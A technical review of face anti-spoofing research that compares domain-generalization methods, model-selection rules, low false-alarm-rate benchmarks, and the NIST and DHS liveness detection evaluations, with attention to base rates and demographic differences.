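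A threshold set on one dataset can transfer very badly to another. *Doctor Trigger* (2026) measured this for detecting manipulated faces rather than presentation attacks. It kept one model fixed and set the threshold to reject 1% of genuine faces in one dataset. The same threshold rejected 9.7% in a second dataset and none of the 209 genuine faces in a third. In the worst combination of datasets and target rates, the rejection rate was about 125 times the target. The thresholds came from benign test scores in each dataset, and the paper did not measure how many manipulated faces they would catch.

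### The same problem in general image recognition

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that researchers on other image tasks also chose their models inconsistently. Some did not explain how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because that rule also depends on assumptions about the unseen domain.

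Their test suite, DomainBed, compared ERM with eight special methods on seven datasets. Two consist of altered handwritten digits, and the others include photos, sketches, cartoons and wildlife pictures. For each method and unseen domain, they drew 20 random combinations of settings and chose among the trained models by three rules:

- **Source validation:** choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
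- **Leave one domain out:** train with each source domain held out in turn, choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains, and retrain on all the sources.
- **Test-domain validation:** choose the model with the highest accuracy on some labelled images from the test domain.

Repeating the whole study three times with new random settings, starting weights and data splits required training 45,900 networks. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the seven datasets for ERM and four of the other methods. CORAL matches the means and covariances of features between domains, and MMD matches their distributions using a more general measure of distance.

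| Method | Source validation | Leave one domain out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Adversarial alignment | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

None of the eight special methods beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. With source validation, ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). They attribute this to a larger network (ResNet-50), stronger augmentation and careful tuning. They do not claim to have refuted the earlier methods, which might improve with the same changes.

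On Colored MNIST, IRM and ERM both had about 52% accuracy when models were selected by source validation. With test-domain validation, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. The random search had therefore produced IRM models that relied less on colour, but validation on source data could not identify them.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-domain validation a valid way to compare methods. When they used it, they limited each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain, one per combination of settings, and only at the end of training. Face anti-spoofing papers conventionally choose the best epoch on the test set, which is a looser rule than the one Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject.

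### Objections to DomainBed

Source validation can favor models that use the shortcuts these methods try to avoid. At the invented sites A and B, for example, it would favor a model that used sharpness over one that used paper texture. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* that this bias is an important reason why special methods look no better than ERM in DomainBed.

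One remedy is to balance the validation set. A network first learns to predict an image's domain from the image and its class label, so that its features capture properties such as the background. The method then pairs each validation image with one that has similar features but the opposite label. If every sharp live face is paired with a sharp spoof, a classifier that relies on sharpness will be right only 50% of the time, while one that relies on texture can still be right 80%.

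Li and colleagues averaged 71.2% on Colored MNIST, where the best possible score is 75%, using balanced sets for training and validation and without using the test domain. This is strong evidence that source data can sometimes be enough to reject a shortcut. But colour in that dataset is a single, obvious property, and its link with the label differs clearly between the domains. The small difference in sharpness between sites A and B would give the network much less to learn from. If one dataset has unusual prints, the network could also mistake evidence of a spoof for a property of the domain.

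Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise other doubts about their own results. Some of their tasks may be unrealistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. Perhaps no method can do much better on these datasets, in which case a tie with ERM is weak evidence about tasks where a stable cue is available. Also, 20 random trials may be too few for a method as sensitive to its settings as IRM.

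### Pretrained models under stricter tests

The extra losses in Yusuf and colleagues' CLIP detector added little to plain fine-tuning, which fits the pattern in DomainBed. Choosing snapshots with labelled target images also helped lower the detector's average HTER to 3.74%. Training on one dataset at a time gave an average HTER of 11.36% over the twelve pairs of training and test datasets.

In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) tested 24 pretrained networks. They kept each network frozen, trained a linear classifier on one dataset, and set the threshold on a development split before the final test. The table gives the average of the two error rates, in per cent, for two detectors trained on M. InternViT-6B has 5.5 billion parameters, and DeepPixBiS is a small network designed for face anti-spoofing and trained in full.

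| Detector | Tested on M | Tested on C, I and O |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B | 4.4 | 14.7 to 45.3 |
| DeepPixBiS | 7.9 | 36.5 to 49.7 |

The large network transferred better, but it performed close to chance on its worst dataset. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that pretrained features contain information about spoofs, but that the networks still need explicit adaptation for a new dataset. Their experiment does not show how well an adapted network would perform, and M is a very small training set.

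Error rates can be low even under stricter rules. *DIME* reached an average error rate of 5.43% without using target data to choose the snapshot or the threshold, so that figure is easier to trust than IADG's 8.40%.

### Rules that a developer could follow

Holding out whole source datasets imitates deployment more closely than holding out images, but when there are only three source datasets, each trial model learns from just two. Detectors of this kind do much worse with two datasets than with three, and the best settings for two may not be the best for three. In DomainBed, holding out a domain gave worse results than source validation for every method, though for ERM most of the difference came from Colored MNIST.

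*Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025) describes setting the threshold on the development split of the source dataset, then applying it to every target dataset without recalibration or retraining. A threshold set on the target's development split also stays fixed during the test, but it has already been fitted to labelled images from the new camera. In describing their error measure, Lorenz and colleagues do not specify which dataset's split they used.

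An operator could also adjust the threshold using unlabelled scores from the new site, a form of domain adaptation. In the threshold example, the average score over equal numbers of live faces and spoofs was 0.55 with the old camera. With the new one, it would fall to 0.35, and the operator could lower the threshold by 0.2. But at a real gate nearly everyone is live, so the new camera's average would be about 0.6. The operator would conclude that scores had risen by 0.05, raise the threshold to 0.6 and reject half of all live users. The adjustment works only if the operator knows roughly how common attacks are.

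Testing one model on many datasets also limits the choice of snapshots. *InstructFLIP* (2025) trains on CelebA-Spoof and tests the same model on seven other datasets, so it cannot use a different snapshot for each one. It also reports the average of five training runs with different random seeds.

Repeating runs does not make a score more reliable if each run reports its best snapshot. Over three runs, GAC-FAS had an HTER on M of 5.00% with a spread of zero, but over the last ten evaluations its HTER averaged 12.29% with a spread of 1.29 points. The zero spread shows that training consistently passes through a good snapshot, which does not help a developer who cannot tell which snapshot it is.

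## What larger and independent tests show about deployment

The four standard datasets contain several spoofs for every live face, and researchers chose the types of spoof in advance. In a banking app, nearly every user is honest, so even a small false-alarm rate can affect thousands of customers. Users keep buying new phones, and attackers can switch to whichever spoof works. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), a survey, points out that someone attacking an online identity check works in private and at little cost, and can keep trying.

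If a detector misses 5% of a certain kind of print and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since the same print may fail every time, but the attacker can change the lighting, distance or printer between attempts.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Let $\pi$ be the share of attempts that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of live faces that it wrongly flags. The chance that an alarm is a real attack is

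$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this to an invented detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of live faces.

| Setting | Live faces | Attacks | False alarms | Attacks caught | Alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 900 | 98.9% |
| One attack in 1,000 attempts | 999,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 900 | 8.3% |
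| One attack in 10,000 attempts | 999,900 | 100 | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |

The HTER is 5.5% in every row, but in the second row staff would have to check twelve alarms to find one real attack. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of live faces and still caught 90% of attacks, 47% of the alarms would be real. In practice, a threshold that flags fewer live users also lets more spoofs through, so a detector's usefulness depends on how many attacks it still catches when false alarms are that rare.

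An operator can't easily find this out from daily use, because a successful spoof looks like an ordinary customer. The evidence has to come from staged attacks.

### The twelve-dataset benchmark

Wang and colleagues, who designed SSAN, built a benchmark to measure detection at low false-alarm rates. They combined O, C, I and M with eight other datasets, some of which include masks or waxworks. The benchmark has 2.1 million training images and about 210,000 test images.

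They ran three tests. In the first, they used images from all twelve datasets for both training and testing. In the second, they trained on six datasets, including M and O, and tested on the other six, including C and I. In the third, they swapped the two groups. In each test, they set a detector's threshold to flag 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the live faces from all the test datasets together, then measured the share of spoofs it caught in each dataset.

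The table gives the percentage of spoofs caught at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The number after ± is the spread across test datasets, not across repeated training runs.

| Detector | All twelve in training | First cross-dataset test | Second cross-dataset test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain training | 69.10 ± 34.34 | 3.64 ± 3.93 | 19.00 ± 14.79 |
| DeiT-T, a small transformer | 73.42 ± 30.00 | 1.25 ± 1.04 | 11.30 ± 9.45 |
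| CDCN, a network designed for spoofs | 71.54 ± 32.05 | 0.69 ± 0.74 | 0.58 ± 0.88 |
| SSDG with ResNet-18 | 68.12 ± 39.12 | 0.06 ± 0.06 | 1.94 ± 2.35 |
| SSAN with ResNet-18 | 78.45 ± 31.98 | 6.58 ± 5.56 | 31.61 ± 23.33 |

Even the best detector missed more than nine in ten spoofs in the first cross-dataset test. If one in every 1,000 attempts were an attack, 44% of SSAN's alarms would be real attacks, based on its performance on familiar datasets. Based on its performance in the first cross-dataset test, 6% would be real, and SSAN would miss 934 of every 1,000 attacks.

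SSDG did worse than plain training in both cross-dataset tests. In the first, at a 0.1% false alarm rate, it did worse than guessing, which would catch 0.1% of spoofs. Its scores still helped separate spoofs from live faces, since at a 10% false alarm rate it caught 53% of spoofs, close to the 56% for plain training. It did badly at the lower rate because a few live faces had more spoof-like scores than almost all the spoofs.

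The first cross-dataset test has 26,905 live images, so about 27 of them determine the threshold for 0.1% false alarms, and several could be frames from the same video. The exact figures in the table could therefore change with just a few different images. The comparison between SSDG and plain training is more reliable, because SSDG was also far behind at 1% false alarms, where about ten times as many images determine the threshold (3.3% against 17.5% in the first cross-dataset test, and 7.2% against 41.5% in the second).

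Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why SSDG did worse than plain training. SSDG treats the spoofs from each dataset as a separate group, so with many datasets it may push apart spoofs that look alike. Live faces also vary more in a large collection, which makes them harder to align. Wang and colleagues ran SSDG with its default settings, and tuning might have narrowed the gap, but Sun and colleagues also found SSDG worse than plain training when they re-tested it.

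The evidence for SSAN is less consistent. It was the best detector at every false-alarm rate in this benchmark, which SSAN's designers built, but Sun and colleagues found it ten points worse than plain training on the four standard datasets. All the benchmark's thresholds also come from the test images.

### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

Companies can train on far more faces than academic researchers have, so their products may do better than these detectors. NIST tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers in early 2023 and published the results in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023). Developers submitted finished software, and NIST ran it on images the developers had never seen, from about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 live presentations. Most of the images were still photos from a colour camera in a fixed position.

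NIST tested nine types of attack but named only those that several developers detected well, partly to discourage developers from tuning their software to the test. The table covers impersonation detection, with each algorithm's threshold set so that it flagged 1% of live faces as attacks. The last two columns give the percentage of attacks missed.

| Attack | Images | Best algorithm | Tenth-best algorithm |
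|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen, edges visible | 1,417 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Print or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0 | 6 |
| Undisclosed, type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2 | 42 |
| Undisclosed, type 1 | 1,119 | 7 | 47 |
| Undisclosed, type 4 | 619 | 13 | 59 |

The best products detected prints and screens, the main attacks in O, C, I and M, almost perfectly. Some other attacks were much harder, and more than half of the 82 algorithms missed about 90% or more of type 1 attacks. A perfect score on few images also needs some caution. Even if every image were independent, zero misses among 207 images would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%.

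Comparing the two rows for prints and screens comes close to directly testing whether the algorithms rely on a shortcut. The first row covers attacks in which the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands are usually visible, and the second covers attacks where the view is zoomed in to exclude them. Ngan and colleagues report that errors rose for all algorithms when those cues were missing, in some cases steeply.

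The effect was larger for some products in a second task, detecting people who hide their own identity. One algorithm from the company Aware missed 8% of the prints and screens with visible edges and 31% of the zoomed ones. (Contrary to the general statement, the tables for this task include an algorithm whose miss rate fell, from 47% to 30%.) Attackers can keep the edges out of view by holding the picture closer, so a detector that relies on the edges is easy to defeat.

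No product was best against every type of attack. One algorithm from ID R&D missed none of the ordinary prints and screens but missed 42% of types 4 and 7, while one from CyberLink missed only 1.2% of type 7. NIST said in its news release that no algorithm detected all the types of attack.

Adding the scores of four algorithms worked better than using any one of them alone for most attacks. It cut the share of missed impersonation attacks from 7% to 0.4% for type 1, but only from 13% to 10% for type 4. Because Ngan and colleagues chose four of the strongest algorithms from the same test, the gain on new images would probably be smaller.

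Some algorithms may have done poorly because the test didn't match their intended use. Two algorithms from the company Yoti returned no result for about 39% of live images. NIST counted these as false alarms, so neither algorithm could come close to a 1% false alarm rate. A product designed for close-up selfies might reject many photos from a fixed camera and still work well on a phone.

The test also excluded depth and infrared sensors, and products that ask the user to blink or turn their head. It did not cover injected video, in which an attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a digital file straight into the system.

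### The Homeland Security tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests products in conditions closer to an online identity check, with volunteers and smartphones. Its first series, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), covered 21 spoof detectors. According to Biometric Update's *Facephi touts ‘exceptional results’ on RIVTD face liveness detection test*, the attacks included prints, pictures and videos on screens, and paper masks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the median product had an error rate of 2% on screens and prints, but the worst had 88%. A buyer who chose a product at random might therefore get one that let in most of the simplest attacks.

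The next series, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), tested 18 detectors in 2025, and the results came out in March 2026. Six were active, meaning the product controls the capture and may ask the user to do something. The other twelve were passive and only analysed images. DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure.

The summary below comes from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

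| Type of product | Number tested | Rejected few enough live users | Stopped enough attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Passive | 12 | 8 | 1 |

Most passive products were therefore convenient for honest users but let in too many attacks. The exception was Paravision's product, which accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of live users. According to Paravision (2026), the next-best passive product missed about eight times as many attacks, which would be roughly 14%.

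Among the active products, one from Idemia Public Security met all the thresholds. It accepted 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of live users, and a check took 23 seconds on average. One from Identy.io accepted no attacks but rejected 6% of live users, just over the 5% limit.

DHS published the results under aliases, so the public can link a product to its score only if the company reveals it. The named results are therefore better than the typical ones, and companies select the comparisons that suit them. Paravision says its product beat the best active system on security, although Identy.io's active system stopped every attack. The claim makes sense only if "best" means the active product that met all the thresholds, which was Idemia's. Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, reports that the second round will use tougher datasets and that DHS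 plans to name the products in the third round.

### New materials and new combinations

NIST's undisclosed attacks may or may not have been in the developers' training data, but researchers testing academic detectors can deliberately leave an attack out of training. In the supplement to the SSAN paper, Wang and colleagues held out one kind of print or replay at a time from datasets C, I and M. SSAN's AUC averaged 98.0% when the training images came from the same dataset as the held-out attack and 88.0% when they came from other datasets. CDCN, which has no component for domain generalization, fell almost as far, from 96.5% to 87.7%. For prints and replays, an unfamiliar attack seems to be a fairly small problem unless the capture conditions change too.

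Masks made of a new material could be harder to detect. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, tested stretchy nylon masks printed with a photo of the victim's face. They bought 28 masks on Etsy and photographed them on 25 people and three mannequins, worn over the face or on the back of the head. The dataset has 51,218 attack images and 3,760 images of 100 live people, all taken with one model of iPhone.

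The test used five published detectors, none of them trained on the new images. Each detector had four versions, each trained on a different three of the datasets O, I, M and CelebA-Spoof. The table gives the equal error rate in per cent, with the spread across the four versions.

| Detector | Person, face | Person, back of head | Mannequin, face | Mannequin, back of head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGUA | 3.39 ± 2.77 | 4.43 ± 0.82 | 4.15 ± 2.37 | 3.39 ± 2.29 |
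| CF | 1.95 ± 0.94 | 6.28 ± 2.96 | 6.66 ± 1.48 | 6.23 ± 1.03 |
| FLIP | 9.07 ± 2.31 | 5.89 ± 1.58 | 15.67 ± 6.37 | 14.87 ± 5.04 |
| LMFD | 12.57 ± 0.91 | 9.19 ± 1.29 | 12.51 ± 1.85 | 11.12 ± 1.45 |
| GAC-FAS | 17.41 ± 20.82 | 28.40 ± 32.13 | 20.00 ± 24.85 | 20.18 ± 23.66 |

DGUA and CF separated the nylon masks from live faces quite well without having been trained on nylon masks. This fits the idea that many new spoofs share cues with old ones, such as blur and missing fine texture. But FLIP's error rate, which averaged 3.0% on the standard tests, was 6% to 16% here.

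The spread for GAC-FAS is larger than its average in every column. At least one version must have failed badly while others did well, so the choice of training datasets mattered more than one would guess from the average. A developer who had only the bad combination of datasets would not have known how much that choice mattered.

Results at a fixed target can look much worse than these equal error rates. At a threshold that let through 5% of the masks on mannequins' faces, CF rejected 29.5% of live users on average, with a spread of 40.7 points.

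Manasa and colleagues attribute the differences between masks worn on the front and back of the head to the shape of the head and the hair. However, they recorded live faces and masks on the face with the phone's front camera, and masks on the back of the head with its rear camera, so part of the difference could come from the camera. All the live participants were Asian, so the results may not hold for other groups.

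### Differences between users and phones

A detector could have a low average error rate and still reject one group of users far more often than another. Ngan and colleagues tested for this on live faces, setting each algorithm's threshold so that it flagged about 3% of white men. The rates for other groups varied by algorithm, and no group was consistently worse off. The groups were uneven in size, with about 15,100 images of white people, 3,600 of Black people and 1,400 of Asian people.

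This is only partly reassuring. The analysis grouped people by race and sex but did not measure skin tone, which affects how much light reaches the camera. The volunteers also sat in front of a fixed camera, where dark or unevenly lit faces are probably less common than in selfies taken at home. Even with "no consistent pattern" across many products, a user's bank may have chosen one that works less well for that user's group.

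Results by skin tone exist for at least one product. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports Idemia's announcement that its detector caught every spoof in RIVTD for each gender, race and skin-tone group. This strong result is the company's own account, and it concerns missed attacks. Unequal treatment of honest users would appear as differences between groups in the share of live faces rejected.

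The evidence for age is stronger. Biometric Update reports that active products in RIVTD had an error rate of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over. Paravision, which sells a passive product and benefits from the comparison, says that some active products in RIVR also made more errors with older users. This may be because active checks require people to follow instructions quickly. If so, making the image features less sensitive to style would not help.

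Error rates in RIVTD also varied with the phone. Finding out why requires varying the phone and the surroundings separately. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) describes a test of commercial detectors with three smartphones and three capture scenarios, one with automatic selfie capture. This design can separate the effect of the phone from that of the capture procedure, whereas two academic datasets usually differ in both.

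### What a laboratory certificate covers

Many products have a certificate from a laboratory such as iBeta, a US company that tests spoof detectors against ISO/IEC 30107-3. Level 1 uses cheap, simple spoofs, and Level 2 uses more elaborate ones. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) equates these levels with attack classes A and B in RIVR. RIVR also had a class C, so by this comparison a Level 2 certificate does not show how well a product detects the hardest attacks.

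The classes matter because a product can do well on some and not on others. Aware entered an active and a passive detector. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, the company announced that the active detector blocked all attacks in classes A and B and the passive one blocked all attacks in class C. A buyer would still need to know how the active detector did on class C and how the passive one did on classes A and B.

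Certification can also understate how often a product rejects honest users. Identy.io's product rejected no live faces in its certification test but 6% in RIVR. The two tests involved different people and procedures, so the results could differ even if the product had not changed.

Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* describes certification as a baseline check and RIVR as the better guide for buyers. Paravision did well in RIVR, so it has a reason to prefer that test, but the distinction is sensible. A certificate can show that a product stopped a given set of spoofs in a laboratory, but it does not cover other spoofs or phones released after the test. Presentation attack tests also exclude injected video.

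### Whitening and style diversification in products

No public test seems to isolate the benefit of whitening or style diversification in a deployed product. NIST received compiled software, and the RIVR results identify products only by alias, so neither set of results links an error rate to a training method. Even if every company described its methods, the products would differ in their training data, networks and thresholds. A proper test would compare two versions of one product that differ only in, say, the whitening loss, using new phones and a threshold fixed in advance.

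The results on nylon masks don't settle the question either. CF, which adapts the statistics of its features, a method related to style diversification, did best of the five detectors on masks worn over a person's face. But DGUA did better than CF in the other three conditions, and the five detectors differ in many other ways.

The closest evidence comes from the twelve-dataset benchmark, on which Wang and colleagues tested SSAN with parts removed. The table gives the percentage of spoofs caught at a 10% false alarm rate.

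| Version | All twelve in training | First cross-dataset test | Second cross-dataset test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SSAN | 98.3 | 63.6 | 64.5 |
| Without the contrastive loss on exchanged styles | 94.9 | 57.9 | 55.7 |
| Without adversarial alignment | 97.7 | 61.2 | 62.8 |
| Plain ResNet-18 | 96.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 |

In every test, the loss on exchanged styles added more than adversarial alignment did, between 3 and 9 points. But in the second cross-dataset test, SSAN without this loss was almost eight points worse than plain training, and the full method was only one point better, so most of the loss's benefit there made up for a weakness in the rest of SSAN's design. These figures are for a false-alarm rate of 10%, at which an app with a million honest users would turn away 100,000 of them. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the ablation at 0.1%, and whitening has had no comparable test on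 this benchmark.
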